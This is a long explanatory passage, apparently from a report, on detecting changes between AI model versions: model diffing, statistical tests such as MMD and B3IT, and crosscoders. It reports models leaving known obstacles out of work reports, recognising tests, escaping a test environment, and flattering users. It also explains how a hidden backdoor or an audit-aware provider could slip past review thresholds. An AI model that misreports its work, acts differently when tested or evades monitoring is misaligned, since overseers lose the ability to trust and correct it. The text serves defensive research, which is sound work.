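OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, along with a lighter model called GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card's summary, which compares both models with GPT-6 Astra. They performed similarly on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also observed regressions in their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules, and adjusted what they refuse. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that OpenAI is investigating why the models leave out these obstacles.

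So OpenAI held one model back partly because of how the model reported its work, then released another that had also got worse in that respect. Presumably OpenAI judged the second regression to be smaller or more acceptable. That may be reasonable, but the tolerance is then a matter of judgment, and people outside the company can't check whether OpenAI applied the same tolerance both times.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", a heading missing from the alignment tests in the September card. OpenAI may have added this test after its experience with GPT-6.1, which would fit its description of how its tests come about. This approach is limited because somebody has to notice a failure before a test for it is added.

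Newer models are also better at recognizing tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing them than GPT-6 Astra did. A paired comparison assumes that both versions treat an item in the same way. If only the candidate recognizes the test and behaves differently because of it, the change in score is a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI warns that one generation of models may easily identify test environments that looked realistic to the previous one. It also describes a study in which some models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so tests can make a model look worse or better than it is. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, which gives some support for using tests to compare versions.

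OpenAI no longer relies on fixed tests alone to decide whether a model can advance. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that models now need a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to move from there to public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These reviews take place whether or not a model differs much from the last one, so they reduce the harm from a poor comparison but don't improve the comparison.

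### Describing differences that nobody thought to test

No one had written a test that would have caught the problem with the April 2025 update. One response is to apply model diffing to the two versions' answers to ordinary prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, published in February 2026, compares two ways of doing this. Both need only the models' answers, so an outside tester can use them on a model whose weights are secret.

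The researchers took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had each model answer every prompt once.

In the first method, a language model does most of the work:

1. It reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, stating which model shows each property more strongly.
2. Software removes the models' names, converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar descriptions. Without the names, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" land in the same group.
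3. A language model summarizes each group as one hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The hypothesis goes to whichever model the majority of descriptions in the group named. If that majority is below 65%, the researchers discard the group.

The last step reduces noise, but opposite changes can cancel out, as they can in a total. If the candidate became much more verbose on half the topics and much terser on the other half, the descriptions would balance and the group would disappear.

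The second method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and people can often interpret one as a concept, such as mentions of dogs. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use an SAE to analyze text by passing it through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of examining the model that wrote it. Their SAE has 65,536 latents, and they record each one's highest activation anywhere in the text to identify the concepts present. They then count how often each latent is active in each of two models' answers and select the latents with the largest differences. A language model uses examples to write better labels for these latents and summarizes them as hypotheses about how the answers differ.

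For the February comparison, the researchers also gave the reader model the prompt, because the meaning of an answer such as "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

Jiang and colleagues found that their method cost between an eighth and a half as much as using language models alone, partly because they could reuse each text's checklist in later comparisons. It also found larger differences on average. When they applied it to five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, it identified changes without needing a test written for each one. For instance, each generation discussed trade-offs more often, and the models began offering personalized follow-ups from GPT-4.1 onward.

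### Scoring the descriptions

Such a method is hard to evaluate on real models because nobody has a full list of the true differences. *Simple LLM Baselines* therefore proposes three criteria for a good hypothesis.

The first is generalization, or whether the hypothesis holds on new prompts. A language model acting as judge reads answers to 500 further prompts without knowing which model the hypothesis favors. For each pair of answers, it decides which one shows the behavior more strongly or that the hypothesis does not apply. Frequency is the share of pairs to which the hypothesis applies, and accuracy is the share of those in which the judge picks the predicted model. Earlier work had combined the two in a single score, equal to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs with 100% accuracy scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every pair with 55% accuracy.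 The rare but consistent behavior is usually far more interesting for safety, and separate figures let a reviewer look for it.

The other two criteria are interestingness and abstraction level. Interestingness is how much a practitioner would care about the difference if it were real. Abstraction level runs from single characters to general attitudes. Three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on both criteria, and the researchers average the ratings. These scores are useful mainly for ranking, and they depend on the rating models' standards for importance.

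### What the two methods found

The researchers compared three pairs of models. Two of the pairs each contained an open model and a test model fine-tuned from it. The third contained two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Pair | Method | Hypothesis about the changed model | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
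| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | SAE | Gives harmful advice, often as an overconfident simple solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, trained to assume a female user | Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemini, preview version | Language model | Uses tables to organize information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini, preview version | SAE | Uses more table syntax, such as pipe characters | 95.7% | 9.2% |

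In the first pair, both methods detected that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice. The language model's hypothesis applied to only about 17 of the 500 new prompts but was correct for all of them. Only the language model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Both methods missed the hidden behavior in the second pair. They detected that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter and sometimes repetitive answers, a real difference but a side effect of the training. The researchers confirmed that the model did assume a female user when asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding. But an automated rater considered only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts suitable for revealing this assumption. Even on those 57, with 200 answers per prompt from each model, the assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of either model's answers, with no significant difference between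 the models. A larger search, which took 513 suitable prompts from nearly 20,000, gave the same result.

The Gemini comparison is the closest to the developer's problem, since both versions came from a company's ordinary updates. The methods found style changes that Google had not documented, and the researchers' counts confirmed them. Tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers, and mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%. But average accuracy was only 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the SAE, against more than 87% in the two experiments with test models. The researchers suggest that the differences between real releases may be subtler or depend more on context. The methods would probably perform worse in routine use than they did on test models.

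Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but the language model described differences more abstractly. This qualifies the advantage that Jiang and colleagues reported for SAEs, although the February study used an improved language-model method and did not repeat the cost comparison. The researchers also used KL divergence to look for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, and mostly found changes in formatting, such as a heading in place of bold text.

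Either method might well have helped in April 2025. A sycophantic model flatters people in everyday conversations, so the difference should recur across many ordinary prompts. If either method had found that the candidate agreed with users more often, and had reported an accuracy and a frequency for that finding, the uneasy testers would have had numbers to set against the A/B results. This would not have settled the matter, because OpenAI had wanted a more intuitive and supportive personality, and someone reading that the new version "is warmer and more supportive" could have taken it for success.

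### Neither method would catch a well-hidden backdoor

The researchers did not test a backdoor, but judging by the hidden assumption about gender, both methods would probably miss one. The methods can only describe differences that their prompts bring out, and 1,000 ordinary prompts will almost never include a rare trigger.

Even if one prompt did contain the trigger, the methods would probably miss the backdoor. A single odd pair of answers cannot form a group, and a latent active in one extra answer out of 1,000 would differ in frequency by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 13 points for the tables in Gemini. The hypothesis could then be confirmed only if the 500 new prompts also contained the trigger. These methods look for systematic differences, which a backdoor is designed not to produce. Goodfire's amplification could make a leaking backdoor common enough to notice, but it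 requires more than the models' answers.

The side effects might still prompt a review. A developer who expected no change but found that the candidate's answers had become short and repetitive would have good reason to order one, even without knowing about the backdoor. But more careful training could avoid such effects, and harmless updates also change the length of answers. Choosing prompts to bring out a suspected behavior would make the methods more sensitive, but someone would first have to suspect that behavior, which was the original problem with fixed tests.

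The SAE can do more with the training data, which the developer also has. Jiang and colleagues used one to search 10,000 fine-tuning examples from Tulu-3, an open model, for prompt features that tended to occur with particular answer features. They found that answers to certain mathematics prompts tended to include the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then tested the model and found that it had learned this pattern, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and that the pattern partly carried over to programming questions. A language model given the same data had missed the connection. This resembles finding a backdoor from the training data without having to guess its trigger.

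However, nobody had tried to hide the phrase, which came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data. A trigger made of random letters might not correspond to any latent in the dictionary, and someone implanting a backdoor would try to use few examples. If 100 of a million training examples contained the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 would include about one of them, too few to show a correlation.

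## Statistical tests of whether a model's outputs have changed

A model draws its tokens at random, so two sets of answers differ somewhat even when the same model wrote both. A statistical test helps decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Researchers have built sensitive tests of this kind for customers who use an API to send prompts to a model on someone else's servers. These customers can't see the weights and may not know when the provider changes something. The tests are much less useful to a developer deciding on a fresh review, who knows exactly when the model changed.

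### Three bugs in Claude's servers

In August 2025 a growing number of people got worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first bug to August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer texts. Deployments on August 25 and 26 introduced two more bugs. On August 29 a change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share of traffic affected. In the worst hour, on August 31, the first bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ (2025).

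The problems initially looked like normal variation in performance. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and many users noticed nothing, so user reports contradicted each other. Anthropic attributes the problems to infrastructure bugs alone, so comparing Sonnet 4's weights before and after the bugs appeared would probably have shown no change, even though the behavior some users saw was noticeably different from what Anthropic had tested.

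### Comparing two samples of text

A customer could look for such a change by rerunning a benchmark, but the score may barely differ. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with quantized copies, whose weights a provider stores at lower precision to save money. On a standard multiple-choice test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantized copy 77.8%.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the answers themselves. The user chooses some prompts and collects several answers to each from the current API and from a reference, such as a copy of the model that the user runs or the same API at an earlier date. The null hypothesis is that both sources have the same output distribution on these prompts, and the user keeps it unless the evidence against it is strong.

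The test uses a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues use a simple one that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. For each prompt,

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)],

where k is the kernel, E stands for an average, y and y′ are two reference answers, and z and z′ are two answers from the API. If the sources are identical, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and the MMD is zero.

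In the earlier three-token example, with one-token answers, two answers from the reviewed version match with probability 0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.54. Two answers from the harmless candidate match with probability 0.445, and one answer from each version match with probability 0.485. The MMD is 0.54 + 0.445 − 2 × 0.485 = 0.015.

Comparing answers position by position can miss changes in which words appear together. Suppose one model answers "yes, sir" and "no, madam" equally often, while another answers "yes, madam" and "no, sir" equally often. Each word is equally common at each position, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer. Other kernels avoid this problem but need more data. For instance, a kernel that counts only identical answers is of little use when the answers are long, because a small sample may contain no duplicates.

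The user still has to decide how large an MMD is too large. In a permutation test, the user pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the null hypothesis is true, the original split is as arbitrary as the random ones, so its MMD should be similar to theirs. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original. If 12 of 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.012, and a user working at the 5% level concludes that the sources differ. In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues instead repeatedly drew both sets from the reference model. This takes many more reference answers but can detect more differences.

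The method was tested on two kinds of known change: quantization and watermarking, in which a provider biases the choice of tokens so that it can recognize the text later. The prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. The median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%, but power varied widely. The test always detected an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B, but it detected one of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, hardly more than its 5% rate of false alarms.

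### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run the reference themselves. They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints as different from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On the Wikipedia prompts, its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded, passed every test. The researchers disclose this connection and say they didn't share the work with any provider before publication.

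A flagged endpoint is not necessarily worse. On a set of programming tasks, pairs of endpoints with a larger MMD tended to have a larger gap in accuracy, but MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in that gap. Cai and colleagues warn that running the same model on different software can also produce a large MMD, so an honest provider could fail the test.

### When only some answers come from another model

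A provider might send only part of its traffic to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues tested this case by mixing answers from two 70B Llama models with answers from their 8-bit quantized copies. When 20% of the answers came from the copies, the test's power fell to about 5%. This is no better than chance, because the test also raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

The power falls so quickly because the MMD is a squared distance. If a share s of the answers comes from the other model, the average answer moves a fraction s of the way toward that model, and the MMD is s² of its value for a complete switch. At 20% substitution, the MMD is 4% of that value, so the user would need roughly 25 times as many answers to have the same chance of detecting the substitution.

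The same calculation suggests that users would have struggled to detect Anthropic's routing bug with this test. In the worst hour, when s was 0.16, a user whose requests were a random sample of the traffic would have needed about 40 times as many answers as for a complete switch. In early August, when s was 0.008, they would have needed over 15,000 times as many. A user whose requests all went to the wrong servers could have detected the bug much more easily.

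### Prompts on the border

Model Equality Testing works with whatever prompts the user cares about. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead look for prompts whose outputs are sensitive to even very small changes in the model. Their method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied or very nearly tied as the model's most likely first token.

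These prompts are sensitive because of temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The software divides every logit by the temperature τ before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature magnifies the gaps between logits. The table below uses invented logits for a model that chooses between two tokens. An update raises the first token's logit by 0.01.

| Gap between the two logits before the update | Temperature | First token's probability before | First token's probability after |
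|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (border input) | 1 | 50% | 50.25% |
| 0 (border input) | 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |
| 2 | 1 | 88.08% | 88.18% |
| 2 | 0.001 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At a temperature of 1, detecting either change would take a huge number of answers. At 0.001, the border input goes from giving two answers about equally often to almost always giving one of them, while the other input gives the same answer before and after.

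Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Let h be the direction in which an update moves the weights, and let J be the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in the weights into changes in the logits. Then

SNR²(h) = (1/τ²) · hᵀ Jᵀ Σ(p) J h,

where p is the output distribution at temperature τ and Σ(p) = diag(p) − p pᵀ is its covariance matrix. Everything after 1/τ² amounts to the variance of the logit changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. If the logits of all the likely tokens rise by the same amount, this variance is zero and the update is invisible, since only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities.

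The ratio determines how well any test can do. For a small change of size ε and n sampled answers, the best possible test misses the change with a probability close to

Φ(Q − ε √n · SNR),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Q depends on the permitted rate of false alarms (1.645 for 5%). Doubling the SNR therefore cuts the number of answers needed to a quarter.

Their main theorem describes what happens as the temperature approaches zero. Let k be the number of tokens that share the highest logit.

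- If k = 1, SNR² falls to zero.
- If k ≥ 2, SNR² grows without limit, unless the update moves all the tied logits by exactly the same amount.

Chauvin and colleagues call this a phase transition. With a single top token, the probabilities of all the others shrink exponentially as the temperature τ falls, and the variance shrinks with them, much faster than 1/τ² grows. With two tied top tokens, each keeps a probability of one half, so the variance settles at a fixed value while 1/τ² keeps growing. The exception is a direction h that moves the tied logits by exactly the same amount, but almost no direction does this, so the exception is unimportant in practice.

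Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties between logits, even though these should be extremely rare because logits can take any value. They attribute the ties to rounding and to small random variations in how servers carry out the calculations.

### Finding border inputs and watching them

B3IT has two stages. First, the user sends many very short prompts to the API, three times each, at the lowest available temperature. Any prompt that gets more than one distinct answer counts as a border input. The user then samples a few of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each token appears.

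In the second stage, the user samples the same border inputs again, for example hourly or daily, and compares the answers with the record. In the simplest version, a token that appears in only one of the two sets of answers counts as evidence of a change. This would be unreliable with one prompt and three new answers, because three answers from an evenly tied prompt all agree 25% of the time even if nothing has changed. With five such prompts, the chance that this happens for all of them at once is about 1 in 1,000. Chauvin and colleagues used five prompts with three new answers each in their experiments, and averaged the total variation between the old and new answers.

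The evaluation of B3IT used TinyChange, a benchmark made by altering open models in controlled amounts. Nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters were altered by fine-tuning, deleting some weights or adding random noise. Accuracy was measured as the chance that an altered model scores higher than an unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5. B3IT reached 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. For the same money, a version of Model Equality Testing adapted to temperature zero reached 0.61. That version needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, which is the basis for the claim that B3IT is 30 times cheaper. B3IT scored 0.87 even when the model had been altered by only a single step of fine-tuning.

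Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 78% of them. They monitored only 53 endpoints, drawn from an earlier set of 93, checking each one every 24 hours for 23 days, and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. Nobody outside the providers knows how many changes the method missed or whether the other seven were all real, though the TinyChange results make it plausible that most were.

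### The wrong null hypothesis

Both methods test the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. This is sensible for a customer, because the provider has promised a particular model. Developers with a candidate version already know the hypothesis is false, because they changed the weights on purpose.

Either test would flag ordinary updates. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on programming data for 42 steps, with a small learning rate, and compared it with the original on Wikipedia text. The test detected the difference more than half the time, although the training data was unrelated to the prompts. A real update involves far more training. A large enough sample also reveals any difference the kernel can detect, so the p-value would depend as much on how many answers the developer collected as on the update itself. A rule based on the p-value would send practically every update to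 review.

B3IT also gives only a rough idea of how large a change is, although it is excellent at detecting tiny ones. On a border input, a small change in the weights can be enough to make the model output one token every time. If two tokens were evenly tied before, the total variation is then 0.5. A larger change also gives 0.5 if the model always outputs the same one of those two tokens, and gives 1 if it always outputs a third. Updates of very different sizes can therefore get the same score.

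A more useful null hypothesis would be that the candidate differs from the reviewed version no more than a harmless update normally does. Gao and colleagues used a limited version of this idea when they audited commercial endpoints. They accepted both the full-precision weights and a common 16-bit version as legitimate, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed significantly from both. A developer can't list every acceptable candidate in advance, but can measure how much each past update changed the model and use the spread of those measurements to set a review threshold.

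### A threshold from 200 past updates

Suppose a developer has records of 200 past updates, each of which had a full review that found nothing wrong (all figures here are invented). For each update, the developer calculates the average total variation distance from the previously reviewed version, using the same prompts and temperature every time. The median distance is 0.06, and the 95th percentile is 0.12. The developer releases 40 updates a year and wants to review only the unusual ones.

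| Review threshold | Past updates above it | Expected false alarms per year, out of 40 harmless updates | Backdoored update scoring 0.065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 130 of 200 | 26 | Sent to review |
| 0.09 | 40 of 200 | 8 | Missed |
| 0.12 | 10 of 200 | 2 | Missed |
| 0.15 | 4 of 200 | 0.8 | Missed |

With the threshold at 0.12, about 38 harmless updates a year avoid a full review and two get one unnecessarily. The rule would still stop an update that changed ordinary answers much more than usual.

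The backdoored update in the last column began as an ordinary update with a distance of 0.06. An employee then added a backdoor with a trigger that appears in one prompt per million, so the triggered behavior can add at most 0.000001 to the average. The extra training often disturbs answers to ordinary prompts too; suppose this raises the distance by another 0.005. The total of 0.065 is still close to the median, and at least 40 harmless updates scored higher. A threshold of 0.05 would send the backdoored update to review, but it would also send 65% of harmless updates, and the reviewers would have no reason to look at this one more closely.

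If the employee knows the threshold and has access to the test prompts, they could also reduce the distance on purpose by continuing to train the model until its ordinary answers are close to those of the reviewed version. The developer's best response might be to keep some of the prompts secret, though this would not add the trigger to the test set.

### How far to trust the 95th percentile

If future updates resemble past ones, a threshold set in this way from 200 past updates will probably have a true false alarm rate between about 3% and 9%. With only 20 past updates, the range would be about 1% to 25%. OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and at that pace a developer would need 40 years to collect 200. Repeating the same training with different random seeds would provide more examples, as would measuring the small training changes that developers test separately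 before combining them. However, both methods would often produce smaller changes than a full update, so a threshold based on them would be too strict.

The past updates used to calibrate the threshold also have to be harmless. If OpenAI had calibrated a threshold in the week it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it might have counted that update as harmless and set the threshold too high. Distances tend to grow with the number of updates since the last full review, so the developer should compare a candidate five updates away from the reviewed version with past versions that were also five updates away from theirs.

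Adding more measures raises the number of false alarms. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of texts on many linguistic features, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, and uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether each feature's distribution has shifted. A reviewer can therefore see which feature moved. But if a developer tracked 20 independent features and set each threshold at that feature's 95th percentile, 64% of harmless updates would exceed at least one threshold. The paper describes a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, so each feature would get 0.25% rather than 5%. Setting a threshold at the 99.75th percentile would require far more than 200 past updates, and each feature would have to move further before anyone noticed.

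### Unannounced changes and hidden additions

The same backdoor would be much easier to detect if the employee had added it to the running model between releases. Nobody would expect any change then, so "no change" would be the right null hypothesis. Suppose that repeated comparisons of the unchanged model with its own earlier record never give a distance above 0.001. The backdoor's side effects, at 0.005, would then stand out, even though they are too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between releases. B3IT might well detect such a change within a day for a few cents, without anyone knowing the trigger, because the extra training would probably change the model's outputs on some of the border inputs.

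These tests work only if the person changing the model can't recognize them. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that detects likely audit prompts and sends them to the genuine model, while sending other prompts to the substitute. B3IT's prompts may be especially easy to recognize because they are single tokens that the user sends repeatedly at the lowest temperature.

Developers can detect unannounced changes to the weights more simply by comparing the files on their servers with the files they approved. Customers can't do this, but Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that let an outsider verify which code and weights are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced tokens produced per second by less than 3%. Customers would have to trust the hardware maker, and providers would have to offer the service.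 This check would also have exposed a replaced model file immediately. However, neither check would have detected the backdoor if it was already in the weights when the developer approved them.

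## Crosscoders, from chat models to narrow fine-tuning

A statistical test can show that a model's outputs have changed, but not what changed inside it. A crosscoder is meant to describe that internal change. It is a small network, trained on the activations of two models at once, that produces a list of concepts and estimates how strongly each model represents them. A developer could train one on the reviewed version and the candidate version, look at the concepts found only in the candidate, and order a fresh review if there were too many or if any looked dangerous. But early crosscoders presented many old concepts as new and were especially bad at finding small, deliberate changes.

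### One dictionary for two models

The crosscoder is an extension of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Jiang and colleagues used to compare texts. An activation may consist of a few thousand numbers, but a model seems to represent far more concepts than that, so researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to a single number. For an activation a, an SAE computes a strength f_j for each latent j in its dictionary, then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum. Leaving out constant terms,

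f_j = ReLU(p_j · a) and â = Σ_j f_j u_j.

Here p_j is the latent's encoder vector, u_j is its decoder vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the vectors to minimize

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_j f_j ‖u_j‖.

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the L1 sparsity penalty, which discourages using many latents at once, so only a few are active on any given token. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector, ‖u_j‖, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors.

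To train a crosscoder, a researcher runs the same text through both versions and records their activations at the same layer and token. Call these a for the reviewed version and b for the candidate. The crosscoder computes one set of strengths from both activations but has a separate decoder vector for each version:

f_j = ReLU(p_j · a + q_j · b), â = Σ_j f_j u_j, b̂ = Σ_j f_j v_j.

Training minimizes

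‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σ_j f_j (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖).

If both versions represent a concept, both of its decoder vectors have to be long. If only the candidate does, u_j contributes nothing to rebuilding a, and the penalty pushes its length to zero. This works because the penalty is on the sum of the two lengths. If v_j has length 1, giving u_j a length of 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1, but it would raise the joint length, √(‖u_j‖² + ‖v_j‖²), by only 0.005. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an informal Anthropic note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that a penalty on the joint length does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

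The relative decoder norm expresses how far a latent belongs to one version:

r_j = ‖v_j‖ / (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖).

A value near 0 means the latent is found only in the reviewed version, near 0.5 that it is shared, and near 1 that it is found only in the candidate. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a different formula on the same scale, ½ (1 + (‖v_j‖ − ‖u_j‖) / max(‖u_j‖, ‖v_j‖)). The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but differ in between.

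| Decoder norm, reviewed version | Decoder norm, candidate | Candidate's share of the sum | Minder and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.925 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Minder and colleagues count a latent as exclusive to the fine-tuned model when it scores above 0.9 on their scale, while Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.95 on theirs. The latent in the middle row is so classified under only one of the two conventions. Any review threshold based on a count of exclusive latents would have to specify both the formula and the cutoff.

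### Latents that only looked new

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in October 2024 and used them to compare models before and after fine-tuning. The latents' relative norms formed three clusters, one at each end and one in the middle. A natural interpretation was that the latents at the fine-tuned model's end were concepts that fine-tuning had added.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found many of these latents hard to interpret. They compared a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated subjects. To find out why, the team generated artificial activations from known concepts. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 700 concepts and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive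 ones were active more often than the shared ones, as in the real models.

The likely cause is a shortage of latents. A shared latent reduces the error in both models and incurs the penalty twice, so its net benefit is about double that of an exclusive latent. When latents are scarce, training uses them for shared concepts first, and an exclusive latent is worth keeping only if it covers several concepts.

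The two models also had almost the same number of exclusive latents. If fine-tuning had mainly added concepts, the fine-tuned model should have had more. One possible explanation is that a concept both models have but use in slightly different contexts appears as two exclusive latents, one for each model. The count would then partly measure small adjustments to existing concepts.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues partly solved the problem by making the models share about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents and cutting the sparsity penalty on those to 10–20% of the usual rate. The shared latents captured much of what the models had in common. Most of the latents that remained exclusive to one model then had a clear meaning, such as tool use or chatbot behavior, and the method also gave interpretable results on a sleeper agent. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents.

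Minder and colleagues found a more basic fault in the L1 penalty. They trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. It classified 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat version, but most of them were also present in the base version.

One cause is complete shrinkage. In the simplest case, with a single latent, the L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount, λ/2, from the latent's contribution to each model. If that amount is 0.2, and the concept's true contribution is 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, the crosscoder will record 0.8 for the chat model and zero for the base model. The relative norm will then be exactly 1, so the concept will look new even though fine-tuning only strengthened it.

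The other cause is latent decoupling. A shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 has the same penalty as two exclusive latents with one vector of length 1 each, so the loss doesn't favor the correct description. The crosscoder may split one old concept into two, one "removed" and one "added".

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues took each latent that looked exclusive to the chat model and asked how well it would help to rebuild the base model's activations. They found the multiplier β that minimizes

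Σ ‖β f_j v_j − a‖²

over many tokens, did the same for the chat model, and divided the base figure by the chat figure. The ratio is near 0 for a latent that really belongs to the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. They call this latent scaling. By applying it separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its errors, they could also distinguish decoupling from shrinkage.

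To remedy this, they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, here an average of 100 per input. BatchTopK doesn't penalize long decoder vectors, so training doesn't push weak ones to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive latents take up two of the limited places and a shared latent takes up one. With BatchTopK, most of the latents that looked exclusive to the chat model really were, and they were easy to interpret. One responded to "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" but not to the same sentence with Paris in place of Texas. Others responded to harmful requests or to questions about the model's own feelings.

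Minder and colleagues then tested whether these latents affected behavior. They added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. They ranked 3,176 latents by relative norm. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% over the first nine tokens tested in each answer, and the bottom half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Relative norm is therefore a reasonable guide to which latents affect behavior with BatchTopK, but close to useless with L1.

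Even with the BatchTopK crosscoder, a reviewer who read every latent would miss much of what makes the two models behave differently. Over whole answers, using all the latents reduced the divergence between the models by 59%, and using the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more.

### Training on the difference

Most of a crosscoder's dictionary represents what the two models share, which a reviewer doesn't need. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) proposes training an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, b − a, so that whatever is identical in both cancels before training.

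On the same pair of Gemma models, the difference SAE closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage did not depend on a larger dictionary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also found that a difference SAE did better than a crosscoder, on one small model with a backdoor.

The difference SAE captured more of the behavior than an SAE trained on the chat model did, but it explained less of the variance in its input. Dumas and colleagues take this as a hint that some of the difference between two models' activations does not affect their behavior. If so, the size of the activation difference would be a poor basis for a review threshold. A difference SAE also has only one decoder vector per latent, so it provides no relative norm, but latent scaling can still measure how specific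 each latent is to one model.

### An ordinary update with no exclusive latents

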